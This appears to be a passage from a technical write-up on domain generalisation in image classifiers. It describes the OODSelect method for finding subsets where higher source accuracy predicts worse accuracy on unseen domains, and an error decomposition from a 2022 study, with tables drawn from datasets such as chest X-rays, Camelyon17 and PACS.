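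Whether a benchmark is "misspecified" also depends on what it is used for. Someone who wants to sort clip art needs a model that classifies clip art correctly, and OfficeHome measures that directly. If a background cue still works on clip art, using it is not a mistake. The score is misleading only when it is used as evidence about a setting where the cue fails, such as a hospital that takes its X-rays before treatment.

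### Subsets on which the correlation turns negative

A cue can help on average over a domain and still do harm on many of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced OODSelect to find those images. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source domains and measure their source accuracy.
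2. Record which models classify each unseen-domain image correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S and give each image *j* a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

correlation(source accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

5. Measure the correlation on the chosen images with models that played no part in the selection.

The second term, with strength λ, keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The table shows the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The shares are computed from the counts.

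| Dataset | Unseen domain | Models | Test examples | Largest inverse subset | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | another hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
| CivilComments | other demographic groups | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
| VLCS | another photo collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
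| TerraIncognita | another camera location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
| PACS | sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

On the full set of X-rays, the correlation was 0.86. On the subset of 55,000 it was −0.60, so the models with the highest source accuracy tended to do worst on most of the new hospital system's images. Patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set.

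Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues did not test OfficeHome or DomainNet. The most similar dataset they tested is PACS, whose domains are also visual styles, and it has by far the smallest inverse subset. This might mean that style benchmarks contain few images on which higher source accuracy predicts lower accuracy. But PACS has only seven classes, and the experiment used only sketches as the unseen domain, so we can't assume that the 6% figure holds for OfficeHome or DomainNet.

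The subset's negative correlation also held on new models, including ones with different architectures. This partly answers the objection that a search over thousands of images will always find some subset with a negative correlation. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method does more than pick out hard images.

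Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If a sketch of a horse is labelled "dog", models that are better at recognising horses will be marked correct less often, so the correlation on such images will be negative. Weaker models would sometimes answer "dog", so these images need not be among the most often misclassified. Label errors are unlikely to account for 77% of the X-rays, but they could account for much of a 6% subset. On DomainNet, where perhaps 5% to 7% of labels are wrong, researchers would have to check the labels before blaming misleading cues.

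The inverse correlations also disappeared for zero-shot vision-language models such as CLIP. On the selected subsets, these models' accuracy on the source domains and their accuracy on the test domains had correlations of 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS and 0.84 on TerraIncognita. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The models were not trained on the source domains, so they could not learn cues specific to those domains, and they may have seen the test images in pretraining.

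The TerraIncognita results are also relevant to the OfficeHome and DomainNet plots. When models were trained on three locations, the correlation over the whole unseen domain was 0.89, whereas Wenzel and colleagues, who trained on one location at a time, found no useful relation. The two studies also used different models, but the contrast suggests that a pattern found with one source domain may not hold in leave-one-domain-out testing.

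### Splitting the error into causes

Correlations across models do not show why any single network fails. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, divide a network's error on unseen domains into four parts. They treat the network as a set of features followed by a last layer, and measure four error rates:

- E₀ is the error on new images from the source domains.
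- E₁ is the lowest error on the unseen domain that any last layer could reach with the same features.
- E₂ is the error on the unseen domain of the last layer that works best on source and unseen domains together.
- E₃ is the network's actual error on the unseen domain.

The actual error is then

E₃ = E₀ + (E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + (E₃ − E₂)

The last column below gives an invented example with error rates of 10%, 16%, 20% and 34%.

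| Part | What a large value means | Example (points) |
|---|---|---|
| E₀ | the network has not learned the source domains | 10 |
| E₁ − E₀ | the features do not separate the classes in the unseen domain | 6 |
| E₂ − E₁ | they do, but no single last layer suits all the domains | 4 |
| E₃ − E₂ | a suitable last layer exists, but training did not find it | 14 |

In this example the most promising remedy would be a better last layer, since the features could support an error of 20%.

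Galstyan and colleagues applied the method to Camelyon17 and a version of Colored MNIST, not to OfficeHome or DomainNet. On the coloured digits, most training methods made the features look alike across the source domains but not in the unseen domain. The classes were still easy to separate in the unseen domain, but the error was usually above 80% because the last layer did not fit the features there. On Camelyon17, the features themselves were the main problem for the better networks.

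They then replaced the Camelyon17 network with a frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and trained only its last layer. The error at the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.0%, close to the estimated minimum of 6.2% for those features. They suggest that researchers should work on the last layer and leave rich features alone. But the original network had no pretraining, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of freezing the features from the benefit of using better features.

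Computing E₁ and E₂ takes labelled images from the unseen domain, so the method can be used to diagnose a failure but not to select a model fairly. It also assumes that each class is equally common in every domain, which is far from true of DomainNet. With some correction for that, it could help explain why linear probing beat full fine-tuning on OfficeHome. A higher E₁ after fine-tuning would mean the features had become worse at separating the classes in the unseen domain. If only E₃ rose, the features would still be good enough, and the problem would be in the last layer.
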